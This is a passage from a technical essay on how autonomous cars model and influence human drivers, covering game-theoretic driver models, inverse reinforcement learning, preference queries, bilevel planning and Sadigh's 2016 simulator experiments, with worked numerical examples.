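which requires q to be above 11/14, or about 0.79. The requirement is much lower if the car can begin the merge and still pull back. If pulling back leaves it with 0 instead of −10, the attempt is worthwhile when 3q > 1 − q, so q only has to exceed 0.25. Edging over slowly can therefore make sense when committing to the merge would not.

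### Whether the person knows the plan

A driver cannot respond to a plan she doesn't know, so Sadigh first assumes only that the driver extrapolates the car's next N steps from what it has done so far. Sadigh then sets this estimate equal to the car's actual plan, arguing that the horizon is short enough for the driver to extrapolate correctly.

To see how much the horizon matters, suppose the car is driving straight and is about to accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared. A driver who expects it to continue straight will be wrong by t²/2 metres after t seconds. After half a second the error is 12.5 centimetres, which hardly affects what she should do. After three seconds it is 4.5 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic except over very short horizons, and warn that it can make a robot car too aggressive.

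But the driver doesn't have to be certain of the car's plan. If she thinks the car will merge with probability m, yielding is worth m to her on average and continuing is worth 3 − 13m, so she should yield once m exceeds 3/14, or about 0.21. Because a crash is so much worse than a delay, a turn signal and a slight drift may be enough to make her yield, as the best-response model predicts. When the stakes are lower, as when two people reach for the same cup, a person has to be more certain of the other's plan for the prediction to hold.

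This model of how a person responds to the robot fails entirely if the person is not looking. It is also unreliable when two plans begin the same way, as when a car moves towards the lane marking either to merge or to see past a lorry. It also fails when the person wants to obstruct the robot. Sadigh concedes that her model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", and bases her case on ordinary encounters.

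A robot can also make the assumption more accurate by choosing plans that are easier to read. Dragan scores a plan by how probable a person would find the rest of it after seeing the first t actions:

P_H(u_R(t+1), …, u_R(T) | x(0), u_R(0), …, u_R(t))

The highest-scoring plan may be less efficient, because the robot may take a detour early on to rule out other explanations of its movement. Her online and in-person user studies suggest that people find it easier to coordinate with robots that plan this way. A merging car could do something similar by signalling and moving clearly towards the gap, instead of drifting along the lane marking until the last moment.

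### Responding one step at a time

An MPC controller does not commit to its plan, because it can still abandon the merge if the driver closes the gap. A driver who has noticed this can take advantage of it, but the best-response model rules out that possibility by assumption.

In a two-step version of the merging game, for example, the car first edges over, and the driver either leaves the gap or closes it. The car then merges or drops back. If she leaves the gap, the merge succeeds and the payoffs are 3 and 1 as before. If she closes it, merging causes a crash and they each lose 10 points, while dropping back gives the car 0 and her 2.5.

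The best-response model assumes that the car will edge over and then merge whatever the driver does. She would then lose 10 points by closing the gap, so the model predicts that she will leave it open and the car will get 3. But once she has closed the gap, the car does better by dropping back. A driver who realises this expects 2.5 points from closing the gap and 1 from leaving it open, so she closes it. The car then gets 0, when it could have got 1 by waiting from the start.

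Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues deal with this by having the driver see only the car's current action at each step and give a noisily rational response to it. The value of each response includes what the car will do afterwards, so she can try to influence the car's later actions. The car still moves first, but only by one step, which lasts half a second in their long-range planner.

In a highway simulation by Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, a robot car comes up behind a slower human driver in the left lane. It has an incentive to drive up close behind her, because this may persuade her to move over. If she stays where she is, the car changes lanes and overtakes, so it can try to influence her without relying on her to move. Tailgating is bad driving, and the researchers point out that the car's aggressiveness depends on the reward its designers give it. They also limit the method to one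 human driver at a time, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

### Equilibrium and limited-depth models

At some junctions neither driver clearly moves first. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, give the example of a car turning right on a red light while another approaches from the left. Each has to choose before seeing the other's choice, so they model the encounter as a game with simultaneous moves and look for its equilibrium, a pair of actions that satisfies

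u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x(0), u_R, u_H*)
u_H* = argmax over u_H of R_H(x(0), u_R*, u_H)

They then tested 25 such models on 43,765 decisions by 3,913 real road users at a busy city junction. In the best-fitting model, drivers choose manoeuvres that form an equilibrium, but they sometimes make errors, and worse errors are less likely. Each driver judges what another vehicle might do by considering one typical path and the most extreme paths that fit its manoeuvre.

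This result weakens the psychological objection to equilibrium models. Drivers may not solve games, but years of experience and shared traffic rules could lead them to act as if they did. The rules probably also help determine which equilibrium drivers reach, since right of way usually settles who goes first at a junction with traffic lights. They give less guidance at a highway merge. All the drivers in these recordings were human, so the data cannot show how people would treat a robot.

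Some of the 25 models limited how many steps of reasoning a driver performs. *Level-k* models, the best-known kind, start from a level-0 driver who ignores everyone else's reasoning. As *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) explains, a level-1 driver gives a best response to level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver gives a best response to level-1 drivers. If level-0 drivers in the merging game simply go, the model predicts these actions:

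| Level | Robot car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Merges | Continues |
| 1 | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Merges | Continues |

A level-2 car merges safely if the driver is at level 1 but crashes if the driver is at level 0 or level 2. When both are at level 2, they crash because each expects the other to give way. A level-1 car waits and never crashes in this game, so more reasoning does not always make the car safer. The predictions also depend heavily on the behaviour assumed at level 0. If the level-0 car stays in its lane instead, drivers continue and cars wait at every level.

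A person's level of reasoning can't be observed directly, so later models let it vary. *Act to Reason* (2021) trains simulated drivers to keep choosing a level as traffic changes, and reports significantly fewer collisions than with fixed levels. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) adds drivers who also consider which kind of model the others are following. Its simplest level includes both accommodating and non-accommodating drivers. For a merging car, this distinction may matter more than how deeply the other drivers reason.

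In *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments*, Schwarting (2021) addresses the question of who gives way by measuring how selfish or altruistic each person is, and uses this to improve predictions of their behaviour. In a simple version, the driver scores an outcome as (1 − w) times her own payoff plus w times the robot's. Going first in the merging game is then worth 3 − 2w to her, and letting the car in is worth 1 + 2w, so she prefers to let it in if w is above 0.5. Knowing w would help the robot predict which equilibrium she favours, although she could still misjudge what the robot plans to do.

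### People who misjudge risks

All these models assume that the person tries to maximise her expected reward, even if she makes mistakes or looks only one step ahead. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, argue that people systematically depart from maximising expected reward when outcomes are uncertain. Noisy rationality cannot represent such a bias because, with two options, it gives the worse one a probability of at most one half, however low β is. Letting β vary with the situation, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* does, doesn't remove this limit unless β can be negative.

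Their risk-aware model comes from cumulative prospect theory, a theory of choice in behavioural economics. It replaces each reward R with a perceived reward v(R):

v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^α′ for losses

The exponents α and α′ lie between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make the difference between two large amounts seem smaller. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. The model also replaces probabilities with perceived weights, based on

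w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a separate exponent for losses. When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. At γ = 0.6, for example, a 5 per cent chance has a weight of about 0.13. The model adds up the weighted perceived rewards for each action, and then applies the usual exponential formula to the totals.

Kwon and colleagues tested a risk-aware model of people on a task in which a person and a robot arm stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it averaged 21. At β = 0.5, noisy rationality predicts that people will build the stable tower 38 per cent of the time. If the risk-aware model raises rewards to the power α = 0.5 and people perceive the probabilities correctly, the stable tower is worth √20, or 4.5, and the unstable one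 0.2 × √105, or 2.0. With the same β, the prediction rises to 77 per cent.

In the laboratory, ten participants built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable one and often reached for the cup the participant wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated that robot as more efficient, but only marginally preferred working with it.

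An online survey asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or accelerate. Running a red light carried a 500-dollar fine, and stopping carried a different fine for returning a rental car late. Most people chose to stop even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice on average. The risk-aware model fitted these answers much better. At 95 per cent, stopping was also the best choice, and the two models did equally well.

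The risk-aware model's better fit to the survey data is less impressive than it looks, because the survey offered only two actions. The models had to match a single percentage in each condition, and the risk-aware model has several more parameters to do it with. Noisy rationality necessarily fits worse whenever most people pick the option with the lower average reward. The laboratory result is more informative because it measures the robot's performance, but a robot that had learned only that most people build stable towers would have done as well.

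The towers were also nearly equal in value. A participant who minded a collapse as much as losing 2 points would prefer the stable tower without misjudging anything, because the unstable one would then be worth 19.4 points on average. In the driving survey, when one option was clearly better, people chose it 93 per cent of the time. The risk-aware model is therefore most useful for close decisions, and it is useful only if the robot knows the person's rewards and probabilities. The human experiments involved single choices. Kwon and colleagues tested sequences of actions only in a simple grid world, where the risk-aware model again predicted better.

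Risk is not the only source of systematic error. Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, also lists people who are still learning, who are too optimistic, or who are wrong about the physics. For the last group, she adds a parameter η for how the person believes the world works:

P(u_H | x; θ, η) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_H; θ, η))

A driver who thinks an icy road is dry will brake too late even if she badly wants to avoid a crash. Without η, the robot would have to attribute her late braking to a low weight on safety or a low β, and would then mispredict her braking on the next dry road.

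## Learning the person's reward function from data

The best-response model and its alternatives all need the driver's reward parameters θ to make predictions. She probably couldn't supply them herself, since few people know how much speed they would give up for an extra metre of clearance. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain her behaviour. An engineer chooses features, records people driving, writes the probability of the recordings as a function of θ, and searches for the θ that maximises it.

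### Five features and one driver

Sadigh defines the five features in her driver model as follows:

| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Road edge | c₁ · exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance to the edge |
| Lane centre | The same form, with d as the distance to the middle of the lane |
| Speed | (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit |
| Heading | The car's heading vector times a vector along the road |
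| Other car | A bell-shaped bump around the other car, stretched along its heading |

The road-edge and other-car features are largest where the danger is greatest, so a careful driver has negative weights on them. The speed feature has the same value at 5 kilometres per hour below the limit as at 5 above it. If its weight is negative, the driver's preferred speed is always the limit, and no weight can describe someone who prefers to go slightly faster. The list of features therefore restricts which drivers the model can represent before the engineer records any driving.

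The 2016 model came from data on one person driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. Data from one driver cannot show how much drivers differ, although a robot can partly compensate by updating θ during an encounter.

Recordings from an empty road would have been useless for planning a merge, because only the fifth feature depends on the other car and its weight could not be estimated from them. If the feature's bump has a scale of 10 metres, a car 60 metres away contributes exp(−36), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so making the weight a thousand times larger would leave the predicted driving unchanged. The recordings have to include situations where the driver must give up something, such as speed or her position in the lane, to keep clear of another car.

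Because the cars on fixed routes never react, a driver has no reason to try to influence them, so her behaviour fits the best-response model. The recordings cannot show whether she would speed up to make another car yield if it could react. Recordings of real traffic, like the junction data that Sarkar and Czarnecki used, may include attempts to influence other drivers, but only among humans, who might treat a robot differently.

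### From recordings to weights

The likelihood applies noisy rationality to the driver's whole sequence of actions, with β set to 1:

P(u_H | x(0), u_R; θ) = exp(R_H(x(0), u_R, u_H; θ)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x(0), u_R, ũ; θ)) dũ

The numerator is large when the recorded actions earn a high reward. The denominator adds up the same quantity over every sequence ũ she could have chosen. With several recordings, the engineer multiplies their probabilities and picks the θ that gives the highest product.

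Suppose a driver yielded in 8 of 10 similar encounters, and let Δ be how much more reward she gets from yielding than from continuing. With only two options, noisy rationality gives

P(yield) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The probability of her record is proportional to P(yield)⁸ × (1 − P(yield))², which is highest when P(yield) is 0.8. The best fit is therefore βΔ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Ten encounters are weak evidence, however, because this value makes the record only about seven times as probable as complete indifference would.

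One frequency also gives only one equation. Suppose the driver gains 2 units of clearance and loses 1 unit of progress by yielding. At β = 1, her weights on clearance and progress then satisfy 2θ_c − θ_p = 1.39, which has infinitely many solutions. If she also yields half the time when she would gain only 1 unit of clearance and lose 1 unit of progress, then θ_c = θ_p, and both must be 1.39. Varied encounters are therefore more informative than repetitions of the same one.

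### Avoiding the sum over all trajectories

For real driving, the denominator is hard to compute because it sums over every possible plan. With only ten settings each for steering and acceleration, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible five-step plans, and the sum changes whenever the search tries new weights.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid the sum by considering only the neighbourhood of the recorded trajectory. They approximate the total reward there with a quadratic, using its slopes g and its matrix of second derivatives M with respect to the actions. The integral then has an exact formula, and the log-likelihood becomes

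log P ≈ ½ gᵀM⁻¹g + ½ log|−M| − (n/2) log 2π

where n is the number of action inputs in the whole sequence. Near a peak of the reward, the first term is a penalty for steep slopes, and the second favours strong curvature. The best θ therefore puts the recorded trajectory close to the top of a sharp peak.

With a single braking input u, the reward might be −(k/2)(u − m)², which peaks at m and is sharper for larger k. If the driver brakes at 1 metre per second squared, a reward with m = 1 and k = 4 makes that braking 7.4 times as likely as one with m = 2 and k = 4, and twice as likely as one with m = 1 and k = 1. With only one recording, raising k while keeping m = 1 would always improve the fit, but variation between recordings limits the best-fitting k.

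This method needs only *locally* optimal driving, meaning that no small change would have improved it. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route. But the method ignores distant alternatives. Braking to let a car in and speeding past it are separate local optima, and if the driver brakes, the approximation uses how hard she braked but not her decision to brake rather than speed past. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which also uses the local approximation, mentions sampling trajectories as another option. Samples can include both manoeuvres, but this approach generally requires solving the driver's planning problem repeatedly while fitting the weights.

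### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The yielding driver's record determines only the product βΔ, so β = 1 with a reward difference of 1.39 fits it as well as β = 2 with a difference of 0.69. A robot that only needs to predict her in similar encounters can use either pair. But the choice of pair matters if she is the passenger in a car that adopts her reward and its designers subtract 1 point for uncomfortable braking. Yielding is then still better by 0.39 with the first pair but worse by 0.31 with the second, so the car yields only with the first.

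Letting β vary with the situation makes the ambiguity worse. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* explains that one person's data is not enough to distinguish what she wants from where she tends to make mistakes, and proposes pooling data from several people with the same goal. This may work for people who receive the same instructions in a laboratory, but drivers on a highway have different priorities.

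A missing feature can also mislead the robot. Suppose that in both cases where the driver refused to yield, a lorry was close behind her. A model without a feature for following traffic treats her refusals as noise and predicts an 80 per cent chance of yielding, even with another lorry behind her. More recordings with the same mix of cases would only make the robot more confident in this wrong estimate. Sadigh acknowledges that designers may overlook a feature, or that the true reward may not be a weighted sum, in which case learning may never converge to it.

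To look for such gaps, a designer could ask a vision-language model what a driver might care about in a particular scene. Fang and colleagues used a similar model in 2026 to choose socially acceptable paths. The designer would still need recordings to find out how much drivers care about each item and whether the model's answer left anything out.

The robot may also mistake a bias for a preference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and then inferred their rewards as if they were noisily rational. Modelling a bias wrongly harmed the inference far more than the bias itself did when the robot knew about it. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable to her as the distant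 one.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who are wrong about the physics, such as a driver who thinks an icy road is dry. The method first gives a person tasks with known goals and infers which beliefs about the physics best explain her actions. It then uses those beliefs to interpret her actions when her goal is unknown. The first step needs more than one task, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behaviour in a single task.

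In a test of this method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft at one of nine possible sites. Participants crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions best fit a version of the game with slower physics. Software then replaced each input with the one that would have the effect the player apparently expected. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

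This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but they may not match what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues note that people might know the true physics and still plan with a simplified version because it is easier. They tested reward learning only on simulated users. In those tests, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards, while IRL that used the estimated beliefs learned accurate ones. Learning the beliefs and rewards together worked much worse than learning the beliefs first.

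### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can never determine a person's true reward, even if we correct for one bias after another. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her mistakes. Her behaviour π reveals only the combination, p(R) = π, and not R or p separately.

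Behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward function. A driver who always yields may like yielding and act accordingly, hate yielding and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and yield by reflex. All three explanations would fit any amount of data on her behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help to identify the driver's reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Since the two together generate the driver's behaviour, they cannot be much simpler than that behaviour. The reflex explanation is close to this minimum, because it consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds very little to the program, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. They acknowledge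 that the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation. Noisy rationality with a positive β is one such assumption, since it rules out a driver who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person does in every situation, so the competing explanations all predict the same behaviour. Their argument therefore matters less when a car only has to predict drivers in the next lane. It matters more when the car adopts its passenger's reward, because a car that wrongly infers that she acts against her own preferences will give her the opposite of what she wants.

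### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so a designer needs to know how much errors in the model affect the inferred θ. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model can cause large errors in θ. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as they like, but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. This person differs from the model only in the probabilities of the exact actions recorded, and real people are unlikely to differ from it in this way.

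Under a further assumption, they prove a more encouraging result:

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D_KL]

Here θ̃ is the inferred value, and D_KL measures how much the person's true action probabilities differ from the modelled ones. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ. The assumption is roughly that once an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again. Because the bound is on the squared error, cutting D_KL to a quarter only halves the bound on the error in θ.

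Hong and colleagues also tested this with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander. They trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred the reward using models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred reward, and small modelling errors never caused a large one. But the reward had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad. That is easier to infer than a driver's five weights, which can compensate for one another.

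Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that many such models are not robust to wrong assumptions about the dynamics or how much people discount future rewards.

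Suppose a reward function gives a driver a bonus for entering a lane and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when she leaves. The bonus cancels out, so it has no effect on her behaviour and the engineer cannot rule it out from recordings. But if the engineer assumes the wrong discount rate, the bonus no longer cancels and may change which action seems best. Hong and colleagues set this kind of ambiguity aside by assuming that the data would identify θ uniquely if the model were right, which partly explains their more hopeful conclusion.

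An engineer can at least check the predictions on recordings she did not use for fitting, preferably from different situations. This would expose the missing lorry feature, but not a reward that predicts well for the wrong reasons.

### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to record. Emergencies are rare, and a person may be unable to demonstrate how she would like a car to drive. Sadigh's alternative is to show her two short trajectories, A and B, and ask which she prefers. Both start from the same state and the other car does the same thing in each, so they differ only in how her car responds. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the feature totals, the model of her answer is

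P(she prefers A | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · ϕ)), where ϕ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

The robot starts with a uniform belief over all θ of length 1 or less. Sadigh justifies this limit by noting that the scale of θ does not affect which trajectory is better, but it does affect how noisy the answers are. If ϕ has length 1, the formula gives the better trajectory at most a 73 per cent chance of being chosen.

After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every candidate θ by a simpler factor,

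min(1, exp(I θ · ϕ))

where I is +1 if she chose A and −1 if she chose B. Candidates that agree with her answer keep their weight and the others lose some. For example, suppose A offers 2 more units of progress than B and 2 fewer of clearance. One candidate has weights of 0.8 on progress and 0.6 on clearance, which gives A an advantage of 0.4, and another has them the other way round. If she chooses A, the first candidate's factor is 1 and the second's is 0.67. If they began equally likely, they now have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40.

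The algorithm looks for the question that will rule out the most candidates even if she gives the less informative answer:

max over ϕ of min{ E[1 − f_ϕ(θ)], E[1 − f_−ϕ(θ)] }

Here f_ϕ is the factor for answer A, f_−ϕ is the factor for answer B, and the average runs over candidates sampled from the current belief. The search covers only differences ϕ that the car could produce.

The simpler factor keeps the algorithm from asking the person to compare two identical trajectories. Under the full formula for f_ϕ, each answer to that question would have a probability of one half, so the question would get the highest possible score even though the answer would reveal nothing. The simpler factor gives it a score of zero, because neither answer would rule anything out. Sadigh proves that choosing the best question at each step comes close to the best possible strategy, but the proof uses the full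 formula and ignores errors in sampling and optimisation, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

In simulation, an ideal user answered questions according to hidden weights. The algorithm estimated those weights more accurately than versions that generated questions without optimising them or picked them from a fixed set of trajectories. After 200 questions, the algorithm's belief had concentrated near the true values. In a further test that didn't require real trajectories, a fixed set worked just as well, so creating new trajectories seems to help because it is difficult to cover all possible driving in advance.

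Sadigh then had people answer ten questions each, starting every person's estimate from the same reference belief. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered ones. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, so she does not claim that the method personalised the car. She attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator, but the shared starting point and the small number of questions may also have contributed.

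### How people drive and how they want to be driven

A perfect model of how someone drives may still be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later returned as passengers. They rode in cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. The researchers did not tell them which style was their own, and had smoothed it to hide quirks of the simulator.

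Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. On average, participants wanted a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They tended to choose the style they thought was theirs (correlation 0.86), but they were poor at recognising their own driving. The correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40. One participant, watching a replay of her own driving, complained that the car left more room than she would have.

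The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task people chose a more aggressive style on average than their own. Basu and colleagues offered few alternatives, and the simulator did not move, so passengers could not feel the acceleration. The researchers also counted each person's choices on different tasks as separate data points, which may make the average difference look more certain than it is.

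A larger survey found a similar preference. According to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021), researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people about their driving, and most wanted a self-driving car to drive like a less aggressive version of themselves. But the survey relied on people's descriptions of how they drive, and Basu's participants had trouble recognising their own driving.

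Recorded driving is the better evidence for predicting how a driver in the next lane will behave, including any habits she would disown. Comparisons between rides are more suitable for learning what a passenger wants, because she can judge a ride that she would never produce herself. Using her answers to predict her own driving could mispredict it, since Sadigh concedes that the preferences people express in comparisons may differ from the reward they pursue when driving.

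## Computing a robot plan that accounts for the person's response

With an estimate of the driver's reward parameters, the robot can work out her best response to any plan it is considering. It then has to find the plan that scores highest once she has responded:

max over u_R of R_R(x(0), u_R, u_H*(u_R)), where u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x(0), u_R, u_H)

This problem is *nested*, or bilevel, because one optimisation sits inside another. Whenever the robot adjusts its candidate plan, the driver's best response changes, so the robot has to recompute that response before it can score the plan.

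Sadigh describes the two cars as an *underactuated* system, meaning they have fewer direct controls than ways of moving. A crane is underactuated because its operator drives the trolley directly but can move the hanging load only by moving the trolley. Similarly, the robot chooses u_R directly and affects u_H only through the driver's response. Physics gives a formula for the load's swing, but there is no such formula for the driver, so the robot has to run an optimisation to predict what she will do.

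### Cutting in on a driver

In a small example with invented rewards, u_R is how far the robot car cuts in, from 0 for staying in its lane to 1 for a full merge. The driver's change of speed is u_H, which is negative when she brakes. Their rewards are

R_H = −u_H² − (u_H + u_R)²
R_R = −(u_R − 1)² − (u_H + u_R)²

The driver dislikes changing speed, and the robot dislikes falling short of a full merge. Both dislike crowding, which grows as the car cuts in and shrinks as she brakes. Her best response is where the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero:

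−2u_H − 2(u_H + u_R) = 0, so u_H* = −u_R/2

An obstacle model predicts that she will hold her speed, so u_H = 0 and the robot's best plan is u_R = 0.5. An interaction-aware controller replaces u_H with −u_R/2. The robot's reward becomes −(u_R − 1)² − u_R²/4, which is highest at u_R = 0.8.

| Plan | Reward if she responds | Reward if she holds her speed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, u_R = 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.50 |
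| Interactive, u_R = 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.68 |

Compared with the other plan, the interactive plan gains 0.11 when the driver responds and loses 0.18 when she does not, so it is better only if the probability that she responds is above about 0.62.

The robot can also plan for both kinds of driver at once by maximizing its average reward over them. The best plan is then u_R = 2/(4 − 1.5p). At p = 0.62 this is 0.65, and its average reward is −0.35, compared with −0.38 for each of the other plans. Sadigh's planner uses only the most probable response, and she calls planning with a probabilistic model an important next step.

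### How a small change of plan affects the response

In real driving, u_R and u_H are sequences of steering and acceleration inputs, and there is no simple formula for u_H*. Sadigh's planner therefore starts from a guess and improves it by following the slope of the robot's reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H*/du_R)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the robot's plan. The second, the *influence term*, is the effect through the driver's response. The robot can calculate ∂R_R/∂u_R and ∂R_R/∂u_H from the formula for its own reward. It is harder to calculate du_H*/du_R, the rate at which the driver's best response changes with the plan.

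Sadigh finds it by *implicit differentiation*. At the driver's best response, the slope of her reward is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(u_R)

This is true for every u_R, so the left-hand side stays at zero as u_R changes. Differentiating it with respect to u_R gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(du_H*/du_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and therefore

du_H*/du_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The robot now needs to solve the driver's problem only once for each candidate plan. Without this formula, it could change each of its inputs slightly and solve her problem again each time. A plan with five steps of steering and acceleration has ten inputs, so each improvement to the plan would take ten extra solutions.

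In the cutting-in example, the two second derivatives are −4 and −2, so du_H*/du_R is −0.5, which matches the response −u_R/2. The search starts from the obstacle plan of 0.5, where the direct effect is 0.5 and the influence term is 0.25. Both are positive, so the robot should cut in further. At 0.8, the direct effect is −0.4 and the influence term is 0.4, so they cancel and the search stops.

The derivation requires a smooth R_H. The bell-shaped feature in Sadigh's driver model has a usable slope at the point where two cars touch, but a penalty that jumps from zero to a large number there does not.

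Her best response must also be one she can carry out. Suppose the driver can brake by at most 0.3. Once u_R passes 0.6, she cannot brake any harder, but the formula still gives −0.5. A robot that relies on it would choose 0.8 and earn −0.29, while the best plan is 0.65, which earns about −0.25. This error matters because drivers are most likely to reach their braking limit in emergencies.

Finally, the matrix of second derivatives must be invertible. This condition fails if her reward is completely flat in some direction, because many responses are then equally good and the model cannot predict which she will choose.

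### Replanning and local optima

The complete controller repeats the following steps:

1. Measure the positions and speeds of both cars.
2. Take a candidate plan u_R and solve for the driver's best response.
3. Compute the slope of R_R and use it to improve u_R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plan stops improving.
5. Carry out the first action and return to step 1.

For step 3, Sadigh uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of the reward from earlier slopes to reach a maximum in fewer steps. She describes the result as close to real-time.

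Gradient ascent finds a local optimum, which may not be the best plan overall. Merging ahead of the driver and merging behind her are separate local optima, because the plans between them bring the cars close to a collision. A search that starts from a plan to merge behind may therefore never find the plan to merge ahead. If the controller starts each search from its last plan, it can miss a better plan at every step.

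The search for the driver's response can fail in the same way. If it finds that braking gently is better than braking hard, but misses that speeding up would be better still, the robot will plan around a response she is unlikely to make. Starting both searches from several different guesses reduces the risk, but takes more time.

### The 2016 driving experiments

Sadigh and colleagues (2016) tested whether a car planning this way could change what real drivers did. In the control condition, the car's reward was similar to the one learned from a human driver, so it tried to avoid collisions and drive fast. In the experimental condition, they added a reward term for a particular effect on the driver.

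| Scenario | What the added term rewarded | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, cars in separate lanes | A lower squared speed for the driver | Merged in front of her |
| Highway, car ahead of the driver in the same lane | The driver moving left, or in another version right | Blocked two lanes, leaving her the third |
| Intersection | The driver crossing first | Backed up slightly |

Nobody programmed these manoeuvres by hand. The most striking is backing up, which a person could easily read as a signal to go ahead, even though the reward contains no term for communication. The optimisation produced it because the model predicted that a driver with more room would go first.

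Ten people, two women and eight men, then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All had held a licence for at least two years. Sadigh reports significant effects in all three scenarios:

- Drivers' squared speed was lower when the car tried to slow them down (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001).
- Their sideways position depended on the car's reward (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). They moved further left than in the control condition when the car rewarded that (p < 0.0001), and further right when it rewarded the opposite (p < 0.001).
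- More of them went first at the intersection (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

F compares differences between conditions with the variation within them, and the first two values are far larger than chance would produce. However, the second number in each bracket far exceeds the number of participants, which suggests that the analysis counted runs rather than people. The tests are therefore convincing evidence that these ten people reacted, but much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

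Sadigh plotted the drivers' speeds and paths alongside those of a simulated driver who responded exactly as the car expected. The real drivers moved in the intended direction but did not match the simulated one. A robot can tolerate this difference if it only needs the driver to slow down, but it may not if it needs her to leave a gap of a certain length.

The two conditions differed in the car's reward, not in how it modelled the driver, so the study shows that the model is good enough for influencing people, but not that it helps a car pursue its ordinary goals. Sadigh and colleagues also report that the simulated car merged in front of the human driver when it simply had to reach its destination quickly. In their 2018 journal article, they state that planning with the driver's response was more efficient than treating her as a moving obstacle.

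None of the driving took place on a real road, where a wrong prediction could injure someone. Sadigh says real use would need more emphasis on safety and a longer planning horizon. She calls the restriction to one human driver an even bigger limitation, because it is unclear how to model several drivers' reactions to one another. Even if a car can deliberately slow people down or move them out of a lane, whether it should do so is a separate question.

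### Planning further ahead

A short planning horizon can leave out the benefit of a manoeuvre. Overtaking, for example, takes time and effort at first, and the reward comes several seconds later. The 2018 planner of Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, in which the driver responds to the car one step at a time, addresses this by combining two horizons.

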